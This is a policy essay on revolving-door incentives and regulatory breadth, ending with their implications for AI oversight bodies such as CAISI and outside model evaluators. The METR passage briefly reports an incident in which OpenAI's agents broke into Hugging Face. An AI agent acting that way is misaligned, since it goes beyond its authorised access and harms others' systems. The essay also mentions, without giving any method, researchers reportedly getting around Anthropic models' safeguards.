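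An examiner might still approve a firm's applications and later work there because they like the firm, so Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests to see whether career incentives explained the pattern better. Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms that didn't hire them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They favoured future employers more in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left government also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but those who stayed did not.

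The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than others, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards.

Favours were easy to grant. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". They found no proof of explicit deals, but their findings don't depend on any, since a shared understanding or just a social norm would produce the same figures. They also don't conclude that the government should ban examiners from moving to law firms, because the prospect of such a job may attract able people to the patent office and make them work harder.

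Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts face a similar temptation because they grade the debt of firms that might hire them. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Before changing jobs, analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, about 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

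The economist Elisabeth Kempf found that both incentives affected rating analysts. She reports in *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) that analysts produced more accurate ratings when they had better prospects of a job at an underwriting bank, which arranges and sells new securities. A one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood of such a job was associated with a 38% to 44% improvement in accuracy. Kempf also found some signs that analysts did favours for banks. An agency that banned its analysts from joining banks might therefore lose more accuracy than it gained, unless it also changed how it paid them.

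### Prosecutors and bank examiners

The strongest evidence for toughness comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, about 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms.

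In cases that involved damages, lawyers who left the SEC for law firms had won larger sums than their colleagues. On other measures they did no better or worse. If they had been trading leniency for jobs, their results should have been weaker. The difference was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how much a firm specialised in this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive.

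Ability alone may explain the pattern, since better lawyers may win more and get better jobs. The researchers still found the pattern after controlling for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. They add that the explanation makes little difference to policy, because the public gets tough enforcement either way. But it matters to the argument about breadth. If ability explains the results, career prospects didn't make anyone tougher, and a broad mandate that diluted those prospects would do no harm.

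Some lawyers may also have done favours for their future employers. Those who left for specialist firms had weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may have mattered more than courtroom skill for these jobs. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, however, were no more lenient than their colleagues.

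A bigger limitation is that the cases had all reached court. The most valuable favour an SEC lawyer can do is probably to drop an investigation, which leaves no court record. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this problem in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before cases reached court. The researchers could test this only indirectly, by looking at cases with heavy press coverage. A lawyer who wanted to do a favour could hardly have dropped these cases and might have weakened them instead, but the researchers found no sign of greater leniency.

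The hiring firms' interests may explain why SEC lawyers and patent examiners behaved differently. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC may benefit when the agency is aggressive, because it gets more work. But a law firm that files patent applications is worse off when examiners are tough, because it wants its clients to get patents.

Bank regulators seem closer to SEC lawyers. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators who had posted their CVs on a professional networking website. Cochrane (2014) notes that about a tenth of them moved between regulation and industry each year. When enforcement was intense, more people entered and left regulation, though departures rose much less than entries. If banks were rewarding leniency, we would expect departures to rise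 when enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people learn valuable skills by enforcing complicated rules and then sell those skills.

Their data show when people changed jobs but not what they decided beforehand, so individual favours could easily go unnoticed. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) examined decisions by comparing federal and state ratings of the same banks. US law makes federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and both use the same rating scale. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners.

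The revolving door didn't explain why some states' examiners were more lenient than others. The lenient states had sent fewer examiners into finance, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were doing favours for future employers. Leniency was more closely tied to the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment made state examiners about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones, probably because the states wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient.

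Agarwal and colleagues used the share of examiners who moved into finance to measure both the quality of a state's staff and the strength of the revolving door. Their result fits the idea that good job prospects in finance make examiners tougher, but it also fits the simpler explanation that weak examiners miss problems and banks don't want to hire them.

The comparison offers some support for geographic breadth, though for reasons that have little to do with examiners' careers. Both sets of examiners dealt only with banks, but federal agencies cover the whole country and have less reason to worry about employment in any one state. This fits the argument that an agency overseeing many industries depends less on any one of them. Federal agencies may also have had more skilled staff, so their wider territory is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

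### Officials who turn down pay rises

Most research on the revolving door relies on people who have already left government, but *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies officials who are still serving. US law bars senior federal employees from contacting their former agency on behalf of a new employer for a year after they leave. The ban applies to those whose basic salary reaches a set level, so an official who wants the best job options outside government has a reason to keep their salary just below that level.

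The researchers examined payroll records for the whole civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. In 35 of the 151 agencies they could test, unusually many people earned just under the limit. The researchers estimate that about 31% of the employees who faced the choice stayed below the limit on purpose, giving up as much as $11,000 a year. People close to the limit were less likely to accept promotions, although they had generally been strong performers. When the researchers repeated the test with a false limit $20,000 lower, they found a similar cluster in only three agencies. At the SEC, which was exempt from the limit until 2014, the cluster appeared only after the exemption ended.

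This is persuasive evidence that many officials care about outside jobs, but there is weaker evidence that this makes them lenient. The 35 agencies imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than the others, and those they did impose cost companies less. But the group includes the National Institutes of Health and the Small Business Administration, which mostly hand out money and would have fewer rules anyway. Kalmenovitz and colleagues allowed for several differences between agencies, including their powers and the pay in the industries they deal with. They acknowledge that whatever leads staff to stay below the limit could also reduce the number of rules, and they take no position on whether the public would have been better off with more rules.

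The SEC is among the 35 agencies, even though its trial lawyers appeared tough in the earlier research. Both findings may be right. A lawyer can show skill by winning a large case, but an official seems less likely to impress a future employer by writing a rule that is expensive for that employer to follow.

The researchers report that the effect was concentrated in agencies with "broad regulatory powers", by which they mean more autonomy rather than a broader mandate. Such agencies can issue rules without White House review, bring their own enforcement cases, manage their own staff and charge fees to the companies they regulate. Barkow and others recommend some of these powers as safeguards against capture. The same powers may also make an agency's staff more valuable to industry, because an official who has used them knows more about how the agency will use them next.

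The researchers also studied what happened when Congress gave agencies more to do. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the banking crisis, led 25 agencies to work on 451 new rules. Employees of those agencies then became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to earn just under the limit. There was no matching increase just above it, so a general rise in salaries can't explain the change. The new duties apparently made employees more attractive to outside employers, or at least made employees think they were.

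### Where the staff of broad agencies go

The best test of whether breadth weakens the revolving door would be to compare an agency's staff before and after it took on unrelated industries, but none of these researchers did so. The Dodd-Frank comparison comes closest, though the new duties mostly concerned finance, where many of the agencies already worked. That comparison suggests that more duties towards the same industry strengthen the revolving door, but adding other industries could weaken it.

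The next best evidence is where people go when they leave a broad agency. The patent office deals with every kind of technology, so its remit is about as wide as a regulator's can be, but each examiner's work is very narrow. For example, one group of examiners handles the mechanical parts of disk drives, while others handle the signal processing. When examiners leave for private practice, they join law firms that specialise in patents, and nearly half stay in the Washington area.

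Those law firms are numerous. Finnegan Henderson hired the most examiners, 48, while firms in the city of Washington together hired 299. Examiners showed other nearby firms at least half as much leniency as they showed a future employer, although by the defenders' argument, having so many possible employers should have given them little reason to favour any. The number of employers seems to have mattered less than that they all wanted the same thing.

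SEC lawyers also build their careers around their profession rather than an industry. The SEC oversees public companies in almost every industry, but its trial lawyers are experts in securities law, and many leave to practise it elsewhere. Spending a year on a retailer's accounts doesn't make a lawyer more employable in retail management.

The FTC covers most of the economy, but most of its senior officials have had close ties to business. In 2019 the consumer group Public Citizen found that 31 of 41 top FTC officials over two decades had served corporate interests before joining the agency or left to do so. The 31 included 16 commissioners, of whom six were Democrats and ten were Republicans. All nine people who had run the FTC's competition bureau since the late 1990s had such ties to the technology sector, although the bureau deals with many other industries.

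The count of careers shows that a broad mandate didn't keep officials from having ties to the same industry. Public Citizen argued that these ties helped to explain weak enforcement, but the count can't show that because it doesn't distinguish a lawyer who was lenient with a technology company from one who fought it hard and was in demand afterwards.

Revolving Door Project's *The Top Revolving Door Jobs for Ex-FTC Lawyers and Economists* (2020) described a pattern of competition lawyers below the top level leaving for partnerships at large law firms. Such firms have clients in many industries, so a wide remit may prepare officials well for working there. It may also give them a reason to please large companies in general, in which case breadth offers little protection if those companies all want weaker enforcement.

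Japan offers a similar example. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (American Political Science Review, 2026) covers the first job that every former civil servant took after leaving. Senior officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join for-profit companies. Economic ministries tend to have broad responsibilities, but companies evidently still value their officials.

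The payroll research shows no clear relationship between an agency's breadth and its employees' tendency to stay below the salary limit. The Environmental Protection Agency is one encouraging case for defenders of broad mandates, since it regulates hundreds of industries and its employees showed no such tendency. But employees of the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration, which do quite different work, didn't show it either. NASA employees did, and NASA isn't mainly a regulator.

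### The job market for AI testers

An AI regulator's staff would have very different job prospects. Suppose a government merges its model-testing institute into an agency that also covers AI in hospitals, banks and schools. The agency's lawyers can move between industries, so they might later find jobs in any of them. Its model testers would still test models, and hospitals and schools don't build frontier models and have little use for that skill. The merger would therefore leave the testers' best-paid options much as they were, mostly at the companies whose models they examine.

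The tester would have some alternatives. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Large banks also need people who understand AI security. But these jobs exist whether or not the tester's agency also regulates banks. A broader mandate would improve the tester's prospects only if it led companies in other industries to set up their own testing teams, or if the agency moved its testers between industries often enough for them to learn other work.

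People have moved in both directions between frontier developers and government testing bodies. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it has since become CAISSI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. In Britain, the AI Security Institute recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind for senior technical posts. In September 2026 the Revolving Door Project (2026) began publishing a list of AI companies that had hired senior officials from the Biden administration. These moves suggest that governments and developers are recruiting from the same small group, though they don't show that anyone treated a company leniently.

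The same month, a dispute broke out over the independence of private evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An employee had also recently left Anthropic to work at METR. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered evaluators too close to the leading companies.

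METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to testing models. This is a reasonable defence of hiring them, but it also implies that an evaluator would struggle to find experts without ties to the developers.

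Critics also objected to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Ties to a company might make an evaluator too lenient towards it, while a strong fear of AI might make the evaluator too strict. Some of the critics run AI companies, so they have an interest in who tests their models. A broader mandate would address neither complaint, because it wouldn't change evaluators' marriages, past jobs or beliefs.

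It is hard to predict whether AI testers will behave more like patent examiners or SEC lawyers. Developers need people who can find dangerous flaws before release, so a tester who finds one at a government institute has shown a skill they value. But they may be much less eager to hire a tester who then insists on publishing the flaw or delaying the model. The prospect of an industry job could therefore lead testers to search hard for flaws but hesitate to push for publication or delay. An outsider who counted only the flaws found would miss that hesitation.

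An agency could reduce this risk by having officials other than the testers decide what to publish and whether to object to a release. Breadth might help a little here, since managers and lawyers who deal with several industries have more potential future employers. The FTC's record is a reason not to expect much, though. These officials would also depend on the testers to tell them what the tests found.

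Higher pay in industry amplifies whichever incentive is stronger. Patent examiners with about two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, while a new patent attorney in private practice can earn up to $160,000. The gap is probably much wider in AI, where the leading developers compete for a few specialists and can offer them shares. Developers are also growing fast, and patent examiners were most generous to their future employers when those firms were hiring.

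Governments could raise testers' pay or restrict the jobs they take afterwards. Restrictions may deter the people an AI body most needs. Brookings' *Outdated ethics rules may be stymieing the Federal Trade Commission’s efforts* raises this concern about technical staff at the FTC. Keeping such people is already difficult. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with only 64% of those who started in 2008.

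The existing American limits seem to have fairly small effects on both leniency and recruitment. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that abolishing the one-year ban for senior staff would increase leniency by 1.3% and recruitment by 0.1%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which describes another version of their research, reports increases of almost 3% in leniency and 0.07% in recruitment.

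The ban would also do little to restrict AI testers. It stops former officials from contacting their old agency but allows them to advise a new employer behind the scenes. A senior tester could leave the government on Friday, join a developer on Monday and help it prepare for the tests, as long as someone else contacted the agency.

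## What breadth costs in expertise

Critics of broad mandates predict that an agency with too many jobs will do them badly and will rely on industry for knowledge its staff lack. Researchers have tested the first prediction much more than the second. Their best evidence comes from American agencies that combine regulation with other work, such as managing land or handing out grants. There is less evidence on regulators that cover several industries, and most of it concerns utilities.

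### Scoring goal ambiguity

The usual explanation for why broad agencies might do worse is goal ambiguity, or leeway over which goal comes first. Carrigan and Poole describe how staff could spend time working out what matters or lobbying their bosses about it. Staff could also find it harder to connect their effort with any result, which would weaken their motivation, and two officials in the same agency could handle an unexpected event in opposite ways.

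Some researchers measure ambiguity by reading official goals and judging how clear they are. Jung (2009) scored 767 US federal programmes and checked whether different raters agreed. Carrigan instead used the federal government's employee surveys from 2006 and 2008, which each drew more than 200,000 replies. For each agency, he calculated the share of staff who strongly agreed that they could see how their own job fitted in with what the agency was trying to achieve.

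Surveying staff makes sense because ambiguous goals can affect an agency's work only through the people who do it. But some employees may not know their agency's goals because nobody told them, even if the goals are clear. Only a little over half of recipients completed the surveys, though the government weighted the answers to correct for this.

### What the programme ratings show

To measure performance, Carrigan used the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's budget office applied to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He used only the results part of each rating, which covered how far a programme had achieved its goals. He then gave each of 144 agencies a score out of 100 by averaging the scores of its programmes, weighted by funding. The data covered 1,062 programmes in total.

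| Type of agency | Number | Average results score | Staff who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and has other duties | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a pure regulator, while the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Internal Revenue Service have mixed duties. Mixed agencies scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest after Carrigan controlled for their funding and political leanings. The gap was the same when he compared agencies within the same government department. It is a little under half a standard deviation, so many mixed agencies still outscored many of the others.

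At mixed agencies, regulatory programmes had an average rating of 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. Both did poorly, so the ratings don't support the usual view that regulation loses out to an agency's other duties. An industry that had won over these agencies would presumably have wanted weak regulation but generous, well-run services.

Goal ambiguity explains only part of the gap. Agencies whose staff understood the goals better got higher scores, and staff at mixed agencies understood them slightly less well. But controlling for the survey answers reduced the gap only from 9.5 points to 8.2. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, the answers no longer predicted performance, while the gap stayed at 9.5 points.

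Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. The Social Security Administration, for example, had seen itself as being on the side of the people it paid. When Congress told it to judge disability claims, it had to turn many of them down, and the new job nearly tore the agency apart.

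For AI oversight, this suggests that conflict between duties does more harm than the number of duties, which supports Bagley's distinction between agencies whose duties conflict and those whose many duties mostly agree. It also limits what the ratings can show about agencies that cover many industries. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, covers thousands of products but does little except regulate, so it isn't broad in the sense that Carrigan measured.

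### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings came from a White House office with its own political aims. Agencies that experts considered conservative scored higher than liberal ones. An ideological difference about as large as the one between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixed duties. Carrigan adjusted for ideology, but this gap shows that scores could reflect much besides performance. According to *Government Reform, Political Ideology, and Administrative Burden* (2013), managers in liberal agencies were also more likely to say that the ratings took a lot of time and effort.

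Agencies helped set the goals on which the budget office judged them. A review of Carrigan's later book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while destroying an industry. A captured regulator could also score well by meeting goals that suited its industry. The ratings are therefore some evidence of competence, but they reveal very little about capture.

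There were also only 11 pure regulators, and Congress doesn't assign duties at random. It may give mixed duties to agencies whose work is already hard, such as managing public land that ranchers, miners and conservationists all want to use. Carrigan argues that any bias from reorganisation would make mixed agencies look better, because politicians tend to break up the worst ones and leave the better ones in the data. That is a good answer to the objection about reorganisation, but it doesn't address the possibility that these agencies' jobs were harder from the start. Researchers are still looking for better ways to measure agency performance, as *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (Krause and Lewis, 2025) shows.

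### Two bank regulators under pressure

Sharon Gilad's comparison of two bank regulators, which Carrigan and Poole summarise, is closer to the choice facing an AI body that has to prevent several kinds of harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the banking supervisors at Israel's central bank both had to stop banks from taking dangerous risks and protect customers from unfair treatment. The press and politicians in both countries pushed the regulators to do more for customers.

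The Israeli supervisors resisted because they saw themselves mainly as guardians of the banks' soundness. The British authority had no such attachment to either duty and wanted to be a world leader in regulation. It put a great deal into an experimental approach to customer treatment, neglected the banks' risks, and left Britain more exposed to the crisis.

Britain also had a much larger international banking industry, so its regulator's priorities can't explain all of the difference. But the case is still a warning about breadth of harm. The pressure came from people who wanted better treatment for customers, and the banks still ended up with less scrutiny of their riskiest business. Similarly, an AI body under public pressure over chatbots' everyday mistakes could move its best staff away from rarer and more serious dangers.

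### Five African regulators

In 2008 the consultancy Hellerstein & Associates and the Public Utility Research Center reviewed multi-sector regulators in Cape Verde, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Niger and Senegal. *Single-Sector Versus Multi-Sector Regulatory Framework*, which draws on this work, calls the research "mixed" on whether such regulators are more efficient or effective, and concludes that it was too soon to tell.

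The expected savings often depended on conditions that poor countries couldn't meet. A shortage of economists, accountants and engineers is the main reason for sharing them across industries. But when a regulator has very few experts, assigning them several complicated industries at once can keep them from learning any one industry quickly enough, and delay decisions. Regulators that were active in one sector didn't always learn about another or act in it.

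Industries also reform at different speeds. A telecoms market with several competing companies needs different regulatory work from a state water monopoly and can bring in much more in fees. A multi-sector regulator may be tempted to spend telecoms fees on regulating water, leaving telecoms companies to pay for telecoms expertise that the regulator doesn't have. The paper advises against this unless the law allows it.

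All five agencies covered several sectors, so they can't show how separate regulators would have done in the same countries. The paper gives more weight to whether a government adequately funds and staffs its regulator and lets it do its job than to how many sectors the regulator covers. In 2015, Carrigan and Poole still described the evidence on combining different regulatory programmes as relatively limited.

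### Which skills carry over

Whether merging regulators weakens their expertise depends partly on the kind. Lawyers who know how to run a fair hearing can do it for a gas company or a phone company. Much the same is true of accountants who check companies' costs, economists who design price limits, and staff who handle customers' complaints. Engineering expertise carries over much less, since understanding water mains doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a power grid is stable.

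Sharing staff across industries works best when the demand for a skill comes in bursts. Suppose electricity, water and telecoms each need 12 economists and accountants for a year-long price review every three years. If three separate regulators each keep a permanent team, they employ 36 people, most of whom have little to do for two years out of three. A single regulator that holds the reviews in different years can manage with 12. It still needs as many engineers for each industry as separate regulators would.

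The shared team would know less about the companies at the start of each review because it would have spent the previous two years on other industries. The team might therefore be easier to mislead, but it would also have had less time to grow friendly with the companies. Some of its knowledge wouldn't transfer between industries, as Schwartz and Satola warned about tariff experts.

A merger doesn't have to reduce specialist expertise, but it will if the government treats all staff as interchangeable, or saves money on accountants and then cuts engineers too.

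### Spain merges its regulators and changes its mind

Spain has had both narrow and broad energy regulators. It set up an electricity regulator in the mid-1990s and replaced it in 1998 with one for energy as a whole, the National Energy Commission (CNE). In 2013 it merged the CNE with the competition authority and the regulators for telecoms, post, railways and airports to form the National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC).

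According to *Proyecto de Ley de restablecimiento de la Comisión Nacional de la Energía* (2024), a briefing by researchers at Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados, the government wanted the merger to make markets work more competitively and expected to save money by combining similar bodies.

A reorganisation also gives ministers a chance to choose a new board. Spain's merger ended the terms of the old regulators' board members early, and two members of the telecoms regulator, Xabier Ormaetxea and Bernardo Lorenzo, went to court. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could merge its regulators, but could not dismiss their members early just because of the merger unless it had rules to protect their independence.

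The merged regulator, the CNMC, also lacked full control over energy. It gained the power to set the charges for using electricity networks only in 2019, through a decree-law that the government said would bring Spain into line with EU rules on independence (Smartgridsinfo, 2019). Until then the ministry still made some of the most important decisions, so the CNMC's early record on energy is a poor test of what a broad regulator can do.

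In February 2024 the government began work on a law to bring back the CNE. According to Crónica Económica, the energy minister said that the 2013 merger had been done for political expediency and that the changing energy industry needed its own well-resourced regulator. The bill's supporters promised more autonomy and technical specialisation to help Spain cut its carbon emissions. They could also point out that most of the European countries in the parliamentary briefing, including France, Poland and Portugal, have a regulator for energy alone, although Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands have multi-sector ones.

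These are reasons to expect a specialised regulator to do better, but not evidence that it would. The briefing doesn't compare the CNMC's energy decisions with the old CNE's, or compare how the two groups of countries performed. It also doesn't report whether the savings promised in 2013 were achieved.

The CNMC responded with a 94-page report, *Informe sobre el anteproyecto de ley de restablecimiento de la Comisión Nacional* (2024). The title page lists Ormaetxea and Lorenzo, by then members of the CNMC's board, among others. Smartgridsinfo (2024) reported that the CNMC wanted the new regulator to have more freedom to organise itself, more control over its budget, and a say when the government gave it new duties. These concerns were reasonable, because under the government's plan the new CNE would investigate and make a proposal when a company bought a stake in an energy business, but the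 ministry would decide. The new regulator might know more about energy without being any freer from politicians.

In October 2024 the lower house sent the bill to a committee that could approve it without a vote of the full chamber. In February 2026 the merged regulator, the CNMC, was still dividing up its powers under the 2013 law, as its *Resolución de 19 de febrero de 2026* (2026) shows. An early election then put other unfinished energy measures in doubt, according to El Español's *Las subastas de capacidad y escudo social frente a la crisis energética* (2026). Bills that the Spanish parliament hasn't passed normally lapse when it dissolves, so the plan may have to start again. More than two years after the bill went to committee, the new regulator had still not replaced the CNMC. On 4 December the CNMC was proposing new checks on electricity and gas suppliers, El Español's *La CNMC propone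 renovar el control a comercializadoras eléctricas* (2026) reported.

### Specialist divisions and their price

The CNMC already has some of the specialisation its critics want. Separate directorates investigate cases in energy, in telecoms and broadcasting, in transport and post, and in competition. The board then decides the cases, usually in either its competition chamber or its regulation chamber. CNMC's *Resolución de 12 de diciembre de 2025* (2025) set the chambers' membership for 2026. A separate energy regulator would have its own board and budget, but many of the same people would probably study power companies' accounts.

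Specialist divisions let staff work towards one clear goal, even when the agency has several. Leaders can separate the divisions further by hiring from different professions or basing them in different cities. But the staff then lose much of the benefit of working for the same agency, as the Minerals Management Service's royalty collectors found when they needed production data. Divisions can also cause resentment. After a reorganisation of the US State Department, staff came into conflict partly because the department judged them under different appraisal systems, and some felt it had downgraded their work.

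*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to explain why one agency can be a better choice than two, even when its goals conflict, if the work behind those goals overlaps. For example, the Federal Reserve sets interest rates and supervises banks. Critics said that its concern with monetary policy made it neglect supervision before the 2008 crisis. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that each job gave the staff knowledge that helped with the other. If both were right, separating the two jobs would protect supervision but leave each group less well informed.

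Lee compares the drawbacks of broad and narrow agencies. A broad agency has to coordinate its own divisions, while narrow agencies have to coordinate with each other and may duplicate work. A broad agency that keeps its divisions strictly separate can have both problems, because the divisions cooperate no better than separate agencies would and still compete for one budget.

Governments can get some of the savings without a full merger. The paper on multi-sector regulators suggests putting separate regulators in the same building so that they can learn from each other. They could also share a library, training and offices. Regulators would lose little expertise under these arrangements, but the arrangements do little to make an agency less dependent on any one industry.

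Rotation is meant to stop staff from getting too close to the people they oversee. The US Forest Service traditionally moved its rangers around to keep them from becoming too attached to local communities. Rangers did much the same job wherever they went, so they lost little skill by moving. An official who moved from electricity to telecoms would lose far more. If it takes a year to learn an industry, someone who moves every three years spends a third of their career learning, compared with a tenth for someone who moves every ten. Rotation therefore suits lawyers and accountants much better than engineers.

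Another remedy is to make broad agencies consult a narrow one. Before a US federal agency does anything that might harm an endangered species, it has to ask the Fish and Wildlife Service for an opinion. Regulators of banks, hospitals and other industries could likewise consult a single group of AI specialists instead of each hiring its own. But developers that won over those specialists could influence every regulator that relied on them.

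## AI oversight bodies and the firms they test

An AI regulator whose mandate expands to cover hospitals, banks and employers has thousands more companies to oversee, but it may still depend on the same few frontier developers for the models, permission to test them and most of the facts about how they work. Hospitals give it access to people who know a great deal about medicine but often very little about the model inside their diagnostic software. An electricity regulator that takes on water, by contrast, gains a second industry with its own engineers and equipment.

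### Who counts as the industry

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, asked experts what an AI regulator could borrow from the Food and Drug Administration. One difficulty was deciding which companies to regulate. A definition that covers companies building AI systems for internal use would include Walmart, and one limited to companies that build systems would leave out the many that buy a system and adapt it.

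If the AI industry is defined broadly enough to include most of the economy, no single group of companies could easily dominate its regulator, but the broader definition doesn't change who has the information. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites research that found nearly every AI start-up and research lab depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power. The regulator might depend on them too. The AI Now Institute points out that evaluators will probably need cloud computing to run their tests, and that the main American suppliers sell AI products that need oversight.

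Whether a model's users would resist its developer depends largely on who pays when the model fails. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that a hospital will use to read scans. Three more months of testing would prevent $1.5 million of harm to patients, but the delay would cost the hospital $500,000 in savings. If the hospital must compensate patients in full, it gains $1 million from the delay and will want the tests. If it must compensate them for only a fifth of their losses, the tests save it just $300,000, so it will side with the developer, as it would whenever it pays for less than a third of the harm.

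Employers would be less reliable allies than hospitals. When a hiring model wrongly rejects good applicants, most of the harm falls on people who never learn why they didn't get the job and can't easily sue. Employers lose some good staff too, but they may care more about having a cheap, quick tool. They would also have good reason to join developers in opposing rules that bind both, such as a duty to explain each rejection.

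In June 2026, other companies took both sides in a dispute over two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, and they were offline for 18 days. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, was the first company to challenge the order in court. A customer that has built its product on a model loses business when the government withdraws the model, regardless of how strong the safety case is.

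The warning that led to the order came from Amazon. Its researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor, so its motives aren't obvious. But it had the skill to test the models and enough influence to get the government's attention, and few hospitals or banks have both. The most capable critics of a frontier developer may therefore be other large AI companies, which would gain from a rival's trouble but share its interest in light regulation.

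Covering more subjects doesn't guarantee that officials will hear from more kinds of people. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Their subjects included journalism and election deepfakes as well as general rules for AI, and 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach found that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But people from the industry don't always speak for it. The last hearing was for insiders, and some of them were former employees who criticised the companies they had left.

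### The American centre changes its name twice

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute was to help write standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and its early plans covered risks to individual rights as well as public safety and national security. It never had the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

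In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said the center would be industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing and joint research. The 2026 name change to CAISSI was much less significant. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

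NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current remit. The centre tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, helps companies develop voluntary standards, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It also opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and seeks American dominance of international standards.

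The centre therefore tests for a narrow range of harms but has broad functions. It promotes the same companies it tests, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Its conflict is milder than the commission's because CAISI can't license anything. But if an official finds a serious flaw in an American model, foreign regulators would like to know about it, and the centre has a duty not to encourage them to act on it. Some members of the House science committee see a similar problem in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, they have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy.

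Companies give the centre access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Later that month, the department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements, without saying why.

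The centre's funding is also modest. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government technology fund has lent it another $10 million over two years, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. A bill in the House would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire these auditors but would not have to follow their advice.

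### Who controls the testers

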